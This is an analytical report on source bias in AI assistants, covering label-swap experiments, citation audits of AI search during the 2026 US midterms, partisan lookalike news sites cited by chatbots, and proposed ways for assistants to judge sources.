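Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied the stated author of political texts. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. One condition named no author, while others attributed the statements to another model, "a person", or a person from China, France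 or the United States.

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of writer and rater. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements was only 56%. The models came from American, Chinese and French companies, so the high agreement is some evidence against the idea that each one promotes its own country's politics. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because models tend to write moderate statements that few readers would reject outright.

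Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's agreement fell most, by 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, Grok's fell by 14.2 points, Mistral's by 4.5 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

In one example, DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The same thing happened with other nationalities. For example, Grok scored a statement supporting universal public healthcare at 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't fit the American system. These examples are extreme, and the averages are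 a better guide to the usual effect.

Germani and Spitale think the models assume that a person shares their government's position, then judge the person's statement by that position. This is a worse mistake than distrusting a weak source, because a person's nationality has no bearing on whether their argument for a policy is sound. For factual claims, an unexpected source can make the evidence stronger, as when a partisan outlet reports a scandal in the party it supports.

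AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, a press release about the study, recommends hiding the author's identity or asking the model the same question with and without it. Hiding it makes sense when a model is grading an argument, but hiding the outlet behind a news report that depends on anonymous witnesses would remove some of the best evidence available.

### When using the label is justified

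Label swaps measure how much a source's name affects a model's estimate of whether a claim is true, but not how much it should. In the earlier example of a surprising claim, a report from outlet A, with a likelihood ratio of 30, made the claim 61% likely, and a report from outlet B made it 14% likely. Swapping the outlets' names should therefore change the model's estimate by 47 percentage points, and a model that showed no label effect would be ignoring useful evidence.

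If two outlets both had a ratio of 30 but one leaned left and the other right, swapping their names should not change the model's judgment. If the model consistently favored one name over the other, that would be prejudice, even if it never mentioned politics.

How much models trust a source also depends on the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose a paper labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. That is a sensible use of the label. A government registry, for example, is a good source for a date of birth but a poor one on whether officials covered up a scandal. Schuster and colleagues also note that individuals sometimes deserve more trust than institutions. In a 1951 study, Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the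 Soviet newspaper Pravda.

The label should also count for less as other evidence becomes available. If an article links to a court ruling and the assistant has read the ruling, the newspaper's name adds little. An assistant should also avoid counting an outlet's reputation twice, which happens if the search engine has already ranked low-rated sites lower and the model then discounts them again by name.

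By these standards, the preferences in Khan and colleagues' AllSides result could be partly justified and partly prejudiced. Right-leaning outlets have lower average credibility scores, so some preference for other outlets may reflect real differences in accuracy. But the experiment grouped outlets by political lean rather than error rate, and The Wall Street Journal's opinion pages were in the same group as The Epoch Times. To test for prejudice, researchers would have to swap the names of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar error rates. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

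*Brand-as-Memory* describes its main model's preferences as mostly warranted, because their order had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. The model still made individual errors, such as trusting the right-leaning Daily Mail more than the left-leaning Daily Mirror, which Media Bias/Fact Check ranks higher. The comparison covers only eight outlets and relies on contested ratings, so it is weak evidence for or against the preferences being warranted.

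### What models say and what they do

Asking a model about its source preferences often produces misleading answers, though it is the easiest way to learn them. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison, and checked the answers against the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference had the same direction as the actual one but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, or 19%, the stated and actual preferences were both significant but had opposite directions.

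Many of these reversals came from models whose behaviour had been unusual. Unlike all the others, two models favoured younger people over older ones when they chose between facts, but they favoured older people when asked. The models therefore seemed more alike when asked than they were in their choices. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between models was 0.77 for their stated preferences and 0.59 for their observed choices.

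Khan and colleagues also found that the ranking a model gave when asked often differed from the one they inferred from its choices between articles. Stated preferences were usually stronger. For the 60 news outlets, GPT-4.1 mini's percentages had a standard deviation of 29 when it compared only names, close to the value for a strict ranking, and 18 when it also read stories. The model also seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing stories.

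Some of this gap is reasonable, because an article gives the model more to consider than an outlet's name does. The reversals are harder to justify. An auditor who only asks a model to rate outlets could report a bias that hardly affects its answers, or miss one that does affect them. So the scores that models gave outlets in Yang and Menczer's study can't show how an assistant would treat those outlets' articles. To find that out, an auditor has to watch the assistant choose or summarise articles in conditions close to real use.

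Models show a related gap when they judge evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on reports with impossible statistics. One report gave a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide for a sample of 2,400, which is more than 50 times too narrow. When the models reviewed this claim on its own, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

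The researchers then put the same kind of claim into a workplace conversation with three other sources and asked for a single estimate. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the report, Opus scored 0.67 when the report's statistics were flawed and 0.68 when they were valid, so the flaw made almost no difference. A checklist of the exact errors to look for lowered Opus's trust in the flawed report, but also in the valid one. Hiding outlet names would not be enough to make a model weigh evidence well, because technical-looking numbers can also mislead it.

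### Whether newer models behave the same way

Most of these results come from models that are smaller or older than the leading assistants of late 2026. The largest model of known size in Khan and colleagues' study had about 15 billion parameters, and the largest in Schuster and colleagues' had 72 billion. Larger models had stronger source preferences in both Khan and colleagues' study and *Brand-as-Memory*, so there is no good reason to assume the problem disappears with size.

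Song and colleagues ran the most recent replication, but on shopping, hotels and research papers instead of news. Their twelve models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They identified the websites each model favoured, then swapped the website names on pairs of items that met the same requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna chose products under a favoured name 27 percentage points more often than under a disfavoured one. The difference was 20 points for hotels and 14 for research papers.

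The preference could also lead to worse choices. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse item only 2% of the time. These pairs came from ordinary search results, so the items may have differed in other ways. The swaps are therefore better evidence that the name itself matters.

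Newer models can ignore a label in some tasks. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of news comments. People rated flawed comments 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and 2.40 when there was no label. The models' ratings stayed nearly the same whether the label named a human, an AI or both. But the flaw was visible in the comment, so the author's identity was irrelevant. A news report often contains claims that the model can't check from the text, so the label could influence its judgment more.

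Song and colleagues also showed how a preference can arise without anyone intending it. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products sold by invented retailers. In one version, one retailer's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards the models chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time, even when the two products were equally good. Preferences for news outlets could develop the same way if the answers that developers reward in training tend to cite the same few ones.

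Balancing the data so that each name appeared on the better product half the time nearly removed the models' existing preference for Amazon, which fell from 54–63% to 50–52%. Doing this for all news outlets would be a mistake, because it would teach a model that a careful newspaper is no more reliable than a site that invents stories. A developer could instead balance left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records of accuracy, so the model could still learn that some outlets are more reliable than others.

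## What assistants cite in use

A citation audit collects a working assistant's answers and classifies the sources they cite, whereas label experiments test models under controlled conditions. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that assistants mostly cite well-rated news outlets and very rarely cite right-leaning ones, but citation counts can't show why. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, several assistants cited sites that posed as local newspapers to promote candidates. Lists of rated outlets are poorly suited to identifying such sites.

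### Citations in 24,000 real conversations

Most audits use questions that researchers wrote or collected. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) instead used questions from users of AI Search Arena, a platform where a person asks a question, sees answers from two models and picks the better one. Between March and May 2025, twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced 366,087 citations on the platform, 9% of them to news outlets.

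Yang measured an outlet's political lean by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter, the same method he and Menczer had used. Scores run from −1 (shared mostly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mostly by Republicans), and Yang classed outlets between −0.33 and 0.33 as centrist. He counted an outlet as high-quality if Lin and colleagues' combined expert score for it was at least 0.5.

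| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News outlets' share of all citations | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| Left-leaning outlets' share of news citations | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets' share of news citations | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality share, among outlets with a score | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Share of news citations going to the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

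Right-leaning outlets received about 300 of the 32,865 news citations. Left-leaning outlets received roughly 20 to 50 times as many, depending on the provider.

Most of the remaining citations went to a very broad centre group, which includes The New York Times, CNN and The Guardian as well as The Wall Street Journal and the Daily Mail. The left-leaning group contains many outlets that have little to do with American politics, such as Spain's El País, the Chinese portal Sina, the Russian business site RBC and Know Your Meme, which explains internet jokes. Citing RBC to a user in Moscow therefore adds to the left-leaning total. These cases make the left-leaning share hard to interpret, but they don't explain why the right-leaning share is so small.

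The quality figures also need careful interpretation. The cut-off of 0.5 puts Fox News just inside the high-quality group and the Daily Caller just outside it, and the underlying score is partly based on how politically unbiased an outlet is. The percentages exclude the roughly one-fifth of news citations that went to outlets with no score.

Users didn't seem to care which outlets an answer cited. Yang looked at 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose a winner. He used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how each feature of an answer affects its chance of winning:

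P(user prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

The study's model treats an answer's strength as a weighted sum of its features, such as its length and the share of its news citations that are right-leaning. Longer answers won more often, but neither the lean nor the quality of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect. The study used 1,534 comparisons, mostly on non-political questions, so it could have missed a modest preference. Still, a developer who trains an assistant on users' choices probably can't rely on those choices to favor better sources.

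### AI answers and ordinary search results

An assistant usually gets its pages from a search engine, so its citations may reproduce the lean of ordinary search results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, using source ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). All eight returned sources that leaned left on average. Four of the AI products ranked between Google and Bing on credibility, and Gemini ranked last.

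That credibility ranking is weak evidence about news. Wikipedia, which MBFC rates as mediocre, made up nearly a third of all rated results and 41% of Gemini's, so Gemini's position largely reflects how often it cites Wikipedia. Bing came first partly because 28% of its rated results were its own pages.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and again in 2025, covering 243 countries, and compared the AI summaries with the ordinary results. The summaries cited more centrist and right-leaning sources and fewer left-leaning ones. They also cited more low-credibility sources. All these differences were statistically significant, but they may be small. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, discussed earlier, found no consistent difference in credibility.

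Yang describes another comparison, by Jaidka and Furniturewala, that covered more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries with elections. In it, an assistant built from GPT-4o and a news search tool returned more low-quality content than Google News, and its results leaned slightly less to the left.

None of these studies found that citations in AI search lean further left overall than ordinary search results. The small share of right-leaning outlets in Yang's data may therefore come largely from the search results the models received. The evidence on credibility is mixed. In its test with NewsGuard, NPR found that in most cases AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. But the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

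### What five models read about the Senate races

A citation count covers only the last step of a search. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) also recorded the earlier steps in *Inside AI's election news diet*, published through Free Systems, a subscriber-funded research newsletter. They asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the election, collecting more than 15,750 answers.

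The differences between the models began with their search queries. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions, while Grok searched for almost everything.

The models also cited different sources. Most pairs shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government sites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's went to news, and it almost never cited government or campaign sites. The most-cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and The New York Times for Grok.

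An audit that measured only political lean would miss much of this. A campaign site is entirely partisan, but voters can see whose site it is, and it is a good source for what the candidate promises. Yahoo republishes other outlets' stories, so a citation to Yahoo could lead to an article from a conservative or a liberal newspaper, and a count by web domain would treat both as the same source.

Official sources were often missing from other assistants' answers as well. States United, a non-profit that campaigns for free and secure elections, tested assistants on voter questions in *AI and Elections*. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of the 3,481 links. For basic facts such as a registration deadline, a missing official link is probably a worse fault than a lopsided mix of newspapers.

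### Forum AI's 90% failure rate

The most alarming figure came from NewsBench. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported the study's finding that answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time. Forum AI, the company that ran the study, evaluates AI models with its own proprietary technology, so it stands to benefit if developers and the public see a need for outside evaluation.

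The headline figure of 90% covers factual errors, political slant and problems with sources, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, which means at least 54% failed solely because of their political slant or their sources.

According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a bipartisan group of former officials, economists, journalists and others defined good answers, and the company adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. The judges then assessed 12,542 responses from four chatbots. When ChatGPT failed the neutrality test, it leaned left about 16 times as often as right. The ratio was 13 to 1 for Claude and 5 to 1 for Gemini, while Grok leaned right 4 times as often as left. These results are for the text of the answers, which can be slanted even if the sources are balanced.

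Forum AI found that 15% of all responses cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. ChatGPT did so in 51% of its responses on foreign policy, and Grok in 44%. Some citations were hard to justify. Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, in answering what form of government the United States has. Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online ammunition shop, in answering what liberals think about gun regulations.

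These percentages can't be compared directly with Yang's. He counted links, while Forum AI counted answers containing at least one bad link. If 3% of an assistant's links go to state media and each link is independent of the others, the chance that an answer contains at least one such link is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

where n is the number of links. That is 14% for an answer with five links and 46% for one with twenty. An assistant that shows more of its sources will look worse on this measure even if it chooses them equally well.

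### Sites that pose as local newspapers

A lookalike news site presents itself as a local newspaper while serving a political campaign or interest. The tactic predates AI search. By 2022, the conservative-aligned company Metric Media had more than 1,200 such sites, according to the Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) described at least 51 sites, with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed local sport with stories promoting Democrats. CJR's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) reported that people associated the practice mainly with conservative groups, but that it had become popular across the political spectrum.

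NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite partisan lookalike sites and published the results in Politico Magazine on September 25, 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site. Only one answer described a site it cited as partisan. The finding helps NewsGuard promote its labels and its rival chatbot, but anyone can check the count by asking the questions again. The 48.2% depends on NewsGuard's choice of questions, and questions about races where nobody had built a lookalike site would give a much lower figure.

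NPR, which doesn't sell ratings, found a similar problem when it asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon says it covers Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

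The Beacon was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race. The digital security firm VisionHeight identified them as part of a group of 37 sites that mostly promoted Democrats. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites, Huo reports, so the problem isn't inherent in AI search.

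Assistants cited a site on the other political side at least as readily. The Washington Post tested chatbots on election questions in October and found that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes these results and explains that one man controls the site and built it with AI. The Ballot Brief presents itself as an election reference site rather than a newspaper, but it poses the same problem for assistants because he built it to influence their answers. Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides, but began linking to the Ballot Brief often in the Post's second round of tests. An assistant that doesn't cite such a site in one test may therefore cite it later in the same campaign.

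### How a neutral selector produces a skewed count

Suppose an assistant answers questions about a new tax law and never considers an outlet's politics. It discards any article that it can't open or that contains no original reporting, then picks at random from the rest. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published about the law | 300 | 200 |
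| Articles the assistant can open | 240 | 100 |
| Of those, articles with original reporting | 120 | 25 |
| Expected share of citations | 83% | 17% |

The assistant cites left-leaning outlets almost five times as often as right-leaning ones, although it applies the same rule to every article. To produce an even split, it would have to favor right-leaning articles, making each one 4.8 times as likely to be cited as a left-leaning one. Citation counts alone therefore can't show whether an assistant selects articles neutrally.

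The example doesn't show that real assistants are neutral. A critic could reasonably object to the rule itself, because preferring original reporting penalises outlets that mainly publish commentary. An assistant could also apply the rule more strictly to one side. To investigate either concern, an auditor needs to know which articles were available, but a list of citations omits those the assistant passed over.

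### Where a skew can come from

Part of the skew may come from the model's source preferences, since label experiments show that an outlet's name alone can change which article a model chooses. Yang argues that the citation patterns come mainly from the AI systems, not the questions, because the patterns remained after he controlled for topic, intent and country. But his variables explained only 12% of the variation in the left's share and 6% in the right's, and none measured which articles were available. He acknowledges that the study can't separate the model's effect from that of the search system behind it.

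Models from the same provider cited very similar outlets, while models from different providers were often less alike in the outlets they cited. Different search systems could explain this, but so could training, since models from one provider usually share much of it. A trace like Miyazaki and Thompson's can help separate these explanations. If right-leaning articles rarely appear among the pages a model receives, the cause is the search engine or the model's queries. If they appear often but the model seldom cites them, the cause is how the model chooses among the pages.

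A publisher can tell AI companies' crawlers not to read its site. The fact-checking site Snopes told NewsGuard that it had "restricted most AI chatbots from scraping our content". Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, cite research showing that reputable news sites do this more often than sites carrying misinformation. Blocking could therefore lower the quality of an assistant's citations even if the assistant chooses well among the sources it can read. Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran 712 queries about politics, health and the environment through four assistants, and a detection tool classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

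Paywalls can affect which outlet gets cited. In an audit of Canadian news, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that models often covered a paywalled story by retrieving a free version elsewhere. The citation then counts toward the outlet that offered the free version, even if another newspaper did the reporting.

**Licensing deals.** When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, its partners included Reuters, AP, the Financial Times, Time, The Atlantic and Le Monde. All six were among the ten outlets that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data. The deals may have helped, but an assistant might cite outlets this large anyway. A deal is clearly not enough on its own, because News Corp was also a partner and neither of its best-known US newspapers, The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, made OpenAI's top 20.

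*What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* (Gehrke) found that assistants cited different sources for different types of question. Sources controlled by Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic candidate, made up nearly 30% of the citations in answers about issues and about 15% of all citations about her. Fox News and the Washington Free Beacon appeared regularly in answers about controversies. An auditor who asked mostly about policy would therefore find few right-leaning sources, far fewer than one who asked mostly about scandals involving Democrats. Yang's users asked mainly about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, so his 0.3% to 1.2% may not hold for political questions.

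**The supply of reporting.** An assistant can cite only what somebody has published. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (July 2026) described Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had little information about him until he openly posted a set of questions and answers about himself on his campaign site. They soon used it to connect his background to his policies. The Kalamazoo Beacon may have benefited from the same shortage of information, since a detailed article about one candidate's plans has little competition if the local press hasn't written one.

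### What a list of rated outlets misses

Yang found few citations to low-rated outlets, while NewsGuard and NPR found lookalike sites in about half the answers they tested. These findings are compatible because Yang identified news outlets by matching links against lists of known news sites. If a site like the Beacon was on none of those lists, citations to it would have been among the 60% that he left unclassified, so an assistant could score 96% for source quality on his measure and still send voters to the Beacon.

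A blocklist of low-rated outlets would therefore change few of an assistant's news citations, and it would miss new lookalike sites. Rating companies can add these sites once they find them, and NewsGuard had evidently identified the ones it counted. But a campaign site needs to work for only a few weeks, and its owner can move the articles to a new address faster than analysts can review a newspaper.

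A list of permitted outlets would block the Beacon from its first day. It would also exclude honest local newspapers that have no rating, and 28.5% of the news outlets in Yang's data had no quality score. Unless the developer made exceptions, it would also exclude the sites of state election offices and candidates, which are the best sources for some questions voters ask.

Neither kind of list handles unrated sites well, so an assistant needs a way to check such a site when it appears in the results. The Beacon would have been easy to check. Its entire archive was 16 stories about one candidate, and an assistant could have found and reported that without deciding whether the candidate or the site was on the left or the right.

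## Ways to judge a source without adopting someone's rating

An assistant could judge a source without a rating company's scores in at least five ways. It could search only a curated list, score outlets itself against published criteria, keep a record of each outlet's errors by topic, check the claim before judging the outlet, or combine the judgments of people with different politics. All five still involve human judgment, because somebody has to choose the list, the criteria or the people. Checking the claim first depends least on anyone's opinion of an outlet, so it is probably the best default. The other approaches help most when the assistant can't check the claim directly.

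### Searching only a curated list

A developer can choose a set of sources, publish the reasons for including each one, block all others, and have the assistant say so when the chosen sources don't contain an answer.

The clearest evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of this comes from Iceland, which had scheduled an August 29, 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service that answers questions about the EU. Google's Gemini answered the same 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles by experts and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers.

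| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, counting only answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they often contained nothing about the current debate. When they were inadequate, the model usually reported this instead of inventing an answer, as a public service should. The flag rates aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag curated articles only as out of date, and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant.

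Reviewers most often objected that a web page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that it was a secondhand report when the original was available. A list of approved domains addresses only the first objection. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, also publishes opinion pieces by members of the public, and every Vísir page that a reviewer called untrustworthy was one of these. A domain list would have to accept or reject the opinion pieces together with the site's news reporting.

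Einarsson and colleagues also measured the political lean of the cited outlets' audiences. They subtracted the left-wing share of each audience from the right-wing share and averaged the results across 153 citations. The average for the web version was +0.17, to the right of the population, which was close to 0. A second run with the same model, questions and search tool and almost the same prompt gave −0.01. It cited the public broadcaster RÚV 50 times, while the first run never cited it. The runs took place a few days apart and asked for citations in different formats. If such small changes can remove a lean, one citation audit is weak evidence that a model has a lasting political preference.

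A curated list can lean politically too. The outlets that reviewers flagged most had right-leaning, nationalist audiences, so a blocklist based on the flags would mainly remove outlets that opponents of the EU read. Those outlets' standards might justify removing them. But Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers could seem pro-EU, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, too few to show whether they agreed.

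A list of trusted domains has to be part of the search software to have much effect. When researchers put the list in the prompt instead, the share of citations going to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%.

A curated collection can also consist of fact-checked claims. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, on more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare verdicts the same weight as common ones.

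The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when working from memory. When the researchers gave them the most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90, and scores improved by an average of 233% across models. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the models mostly had to find the answer and copy it. The result shows that a database of fact checks works well for claims it already covers. It does not show that models can judge new claims or that PolitiFact's verdicts are fair.

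Ordinary web search was less dependable. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, partly because the model often found the PolitiFact article itself, but two Gemini models did worse with search. The GPT models mostly cited left-leaning sites with high NewsGuard scores. DeVerna and colleagues can't say whether this reflects bias in the models, bias in the search system or a real link between political lean and accuracy.

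### Scoring outlets against published criteria

An assistant could also assess an outlet itself and show its work:

1. The developer publishes questions that apply to every outlet, such as whether it corrects errors and who owns it.
2. The assistant collects evidence for each question from the outlet's pages, a sample of its articles and outside records.
3. It answers each question separately and links to the evidence.
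4. The user sees the answers as well as any total score.

The user can then dispute a particular answer. For example, if the assistant says an outlet has published no corrections this year, the outlet can reply with a link to one.

*Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version by putting 18 questions about each outlet to GPT-3.5. The questions covered the outlet's stance on people such as Trump and Putin, its stance on topics such as gun control, and the factual quality of its reporting. A text classifier then used the answers to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had rated the outlet's factual reporting high, mixed or low. The classifier was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing "high". The best model that rated outlets directly from their names was also right about 57% of the time.

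Asking specific questions may therefore work better than asking for one overall verdict. But the classifier had learned from thousands of MBFC's ratings and the models had not, so some of the classifier's advantage probably came from learning how MBFC rates outlets.

GPT-3.5 also answered from memory, without reading the outlets' pages, so its answers mostly described each outlet's reputation in more detail. The method did worse on little-known and non-American outlets, where an assistant most needs help. Mujahid and colleagues used professional criteria only for political lean. They asked about the 16 policy areas in MBFC's method, and the results matched MBFC's left, centre or right label up to 93.5% of the time. They wrote the questions on factual reporting themselves.

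Another possible criterion is which news sites link to an outlet and which ones it links to. *Mapping the Media Landscape* (Sánchez-Cortés, Burdisso and colleagues, 2024) used these links to estimate outlets' factual ratings and political lean. Its best method separated outlets with high factual ratings from those with low ones 98% of the time, compared with 84% for always guessing "high". But it also predicted correctly whether an outlet leaned left or right about 80% of the time. Outlets tend to link to others that share their politics, so an outlet's lean could affect a credibility score based on links.

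All these systems learned from MBFC's ratings, and the researchers graded them mainly by how well they matched those ratings, so even a perfect match would reproduce any bias in MBFC. A developer who wants to avoid adopting a rating needs a different standard to grade against. The blind check of random articles described earlier could provide one by showing which criteria predict errors. The developer could then give a high weight to publishing corrections if outlets that do so make fewer mistakes, and little or no weight to naming the owner if that makes no difference.

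To build this into an assistant, a developer could have a separate model fill in the form for each outlet and update it every few months. Human reviewers would check a sample, and training could reward only answers that the linked evidence supports. The main weakness is that outlets can learn to meet the form's criteria without being credible. A lookalike news site can write a corrections policy and invent an editor in an afternoon, so the form should require evidence that is harder to fake, such as corrections that other publications can confirm.

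### Keeping a record of errors by topic

An assistant could keep a record of how often an outlet was wrong on each subject and whether it corrected the errors, since a single score doesn't show how the outlet's reliability varies by subject. Checkers would pick random articles on a topic, verify the main claims and log each error with the evidence for it. The assistant would then look up the record for the topic of a user's question.

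The samples will often be small, so the outlet's overall record should count as well. A common way to combine them is

estimated error rate = (errors on the topic + k × overall error rate) ÷ (articles checked on the topic + k)

where k sets how much weight the overall record gets. Suppose an outlet makes errors in 4% of its articles overall, but checkers found errors in 3 of its 20 articles on vaccines, or 15%. If k is 50, the estimate is (3 + 2) ÷ (20 + 50), or about 7%. If checkers had found 30 errors in 200 articles, the estimate would be almost 13%, because the larger sample leaves less room for luck.

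Nobody seems to have tested such a record by topic in an assistant, but Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tested a record over time. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, a third each from those that MBFC gives high, medium and low credibility. Without seeing the outlet's name, Llama 3.3 judged whether each article was accurate, using Google results as evidence. It also looked for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. Recent articles counted for more:

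weight = 1 ÷ (year of the outlet's newest article − year of this article + 1)

A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, turned the results into a rating. It matched MBFC's rating 88.4% of the time, compared with 83.4% when articles of every age counted equally. In a separate test on 60 outlets, using only articles published after Llama's release, the tree matched 92% of the ratings. GPT-5.5 rated the same 60 outlets from its own knowledge and matched 56%.

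Llama could not identify those 60 outlets from the text, so this is good evidence that a model can reach a rater's verdict by reading articles instead of relying on reputation. But MBFC's ratings were still the standard for a correct answer, and the decision tree had an advantage because it was trained on them. The share of articles without propaganda was the second most important factor, after the share of accurate articles. A model could mistake a passionate but accurate column for propaganda, so tone may also matter more than it should.

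Small samples caused the worst errors. The site act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The new article had a weight of 1 and the old ones 0.1 each, so the new one determined 71% of the result. Llama misjudged that article, which made the site's rating too high. The only Fox News article in the data was neutral and accurate, so the system rated Fox highly credible, while MBFC rates it low. One article can't support either verdict, so the system should have returned "unknown".

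The system made no mistakes on outlets with at least eight articles, and Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight. Eight articles may be enough to reproduce a three-level rating, but they are far too few to measure how often an outlet is wrong.

Someone also has to check the articles, and if they check one side's outlets more often, they will find more errors there. If the assistant treated each correction as a fault, an outlet that corrected 18 of its 20 errors would look worse than one that corrected none, so the record should list errors and the share corrected separately. A developer could store the record in a database that the assistant consults during a search, which is easier to update and inspect than anything the model learns in training.

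### Checking the claim before the outlet

The assistant can often avoid judging the outlet at all:

1. It states the claim precisely enough to check.
2. It traces the claim to its origin, such as a court ruling, a dataset, a video or a named witness.
3. It reads the original and checks whether it supports the claim.
4. It looks for independent evidence, counting copies of one report as a single source.
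5. It considers the outlet's record only for the parts that it still can't verify.

The fourth step often involves lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about the source and the claim. The Kalamazoo Beacon's site has a local newspaper's name and a statement about the area it covers, but a search for the site elsewhere turns up NPR's report that it belongs to a network promoting Democratic candidates.

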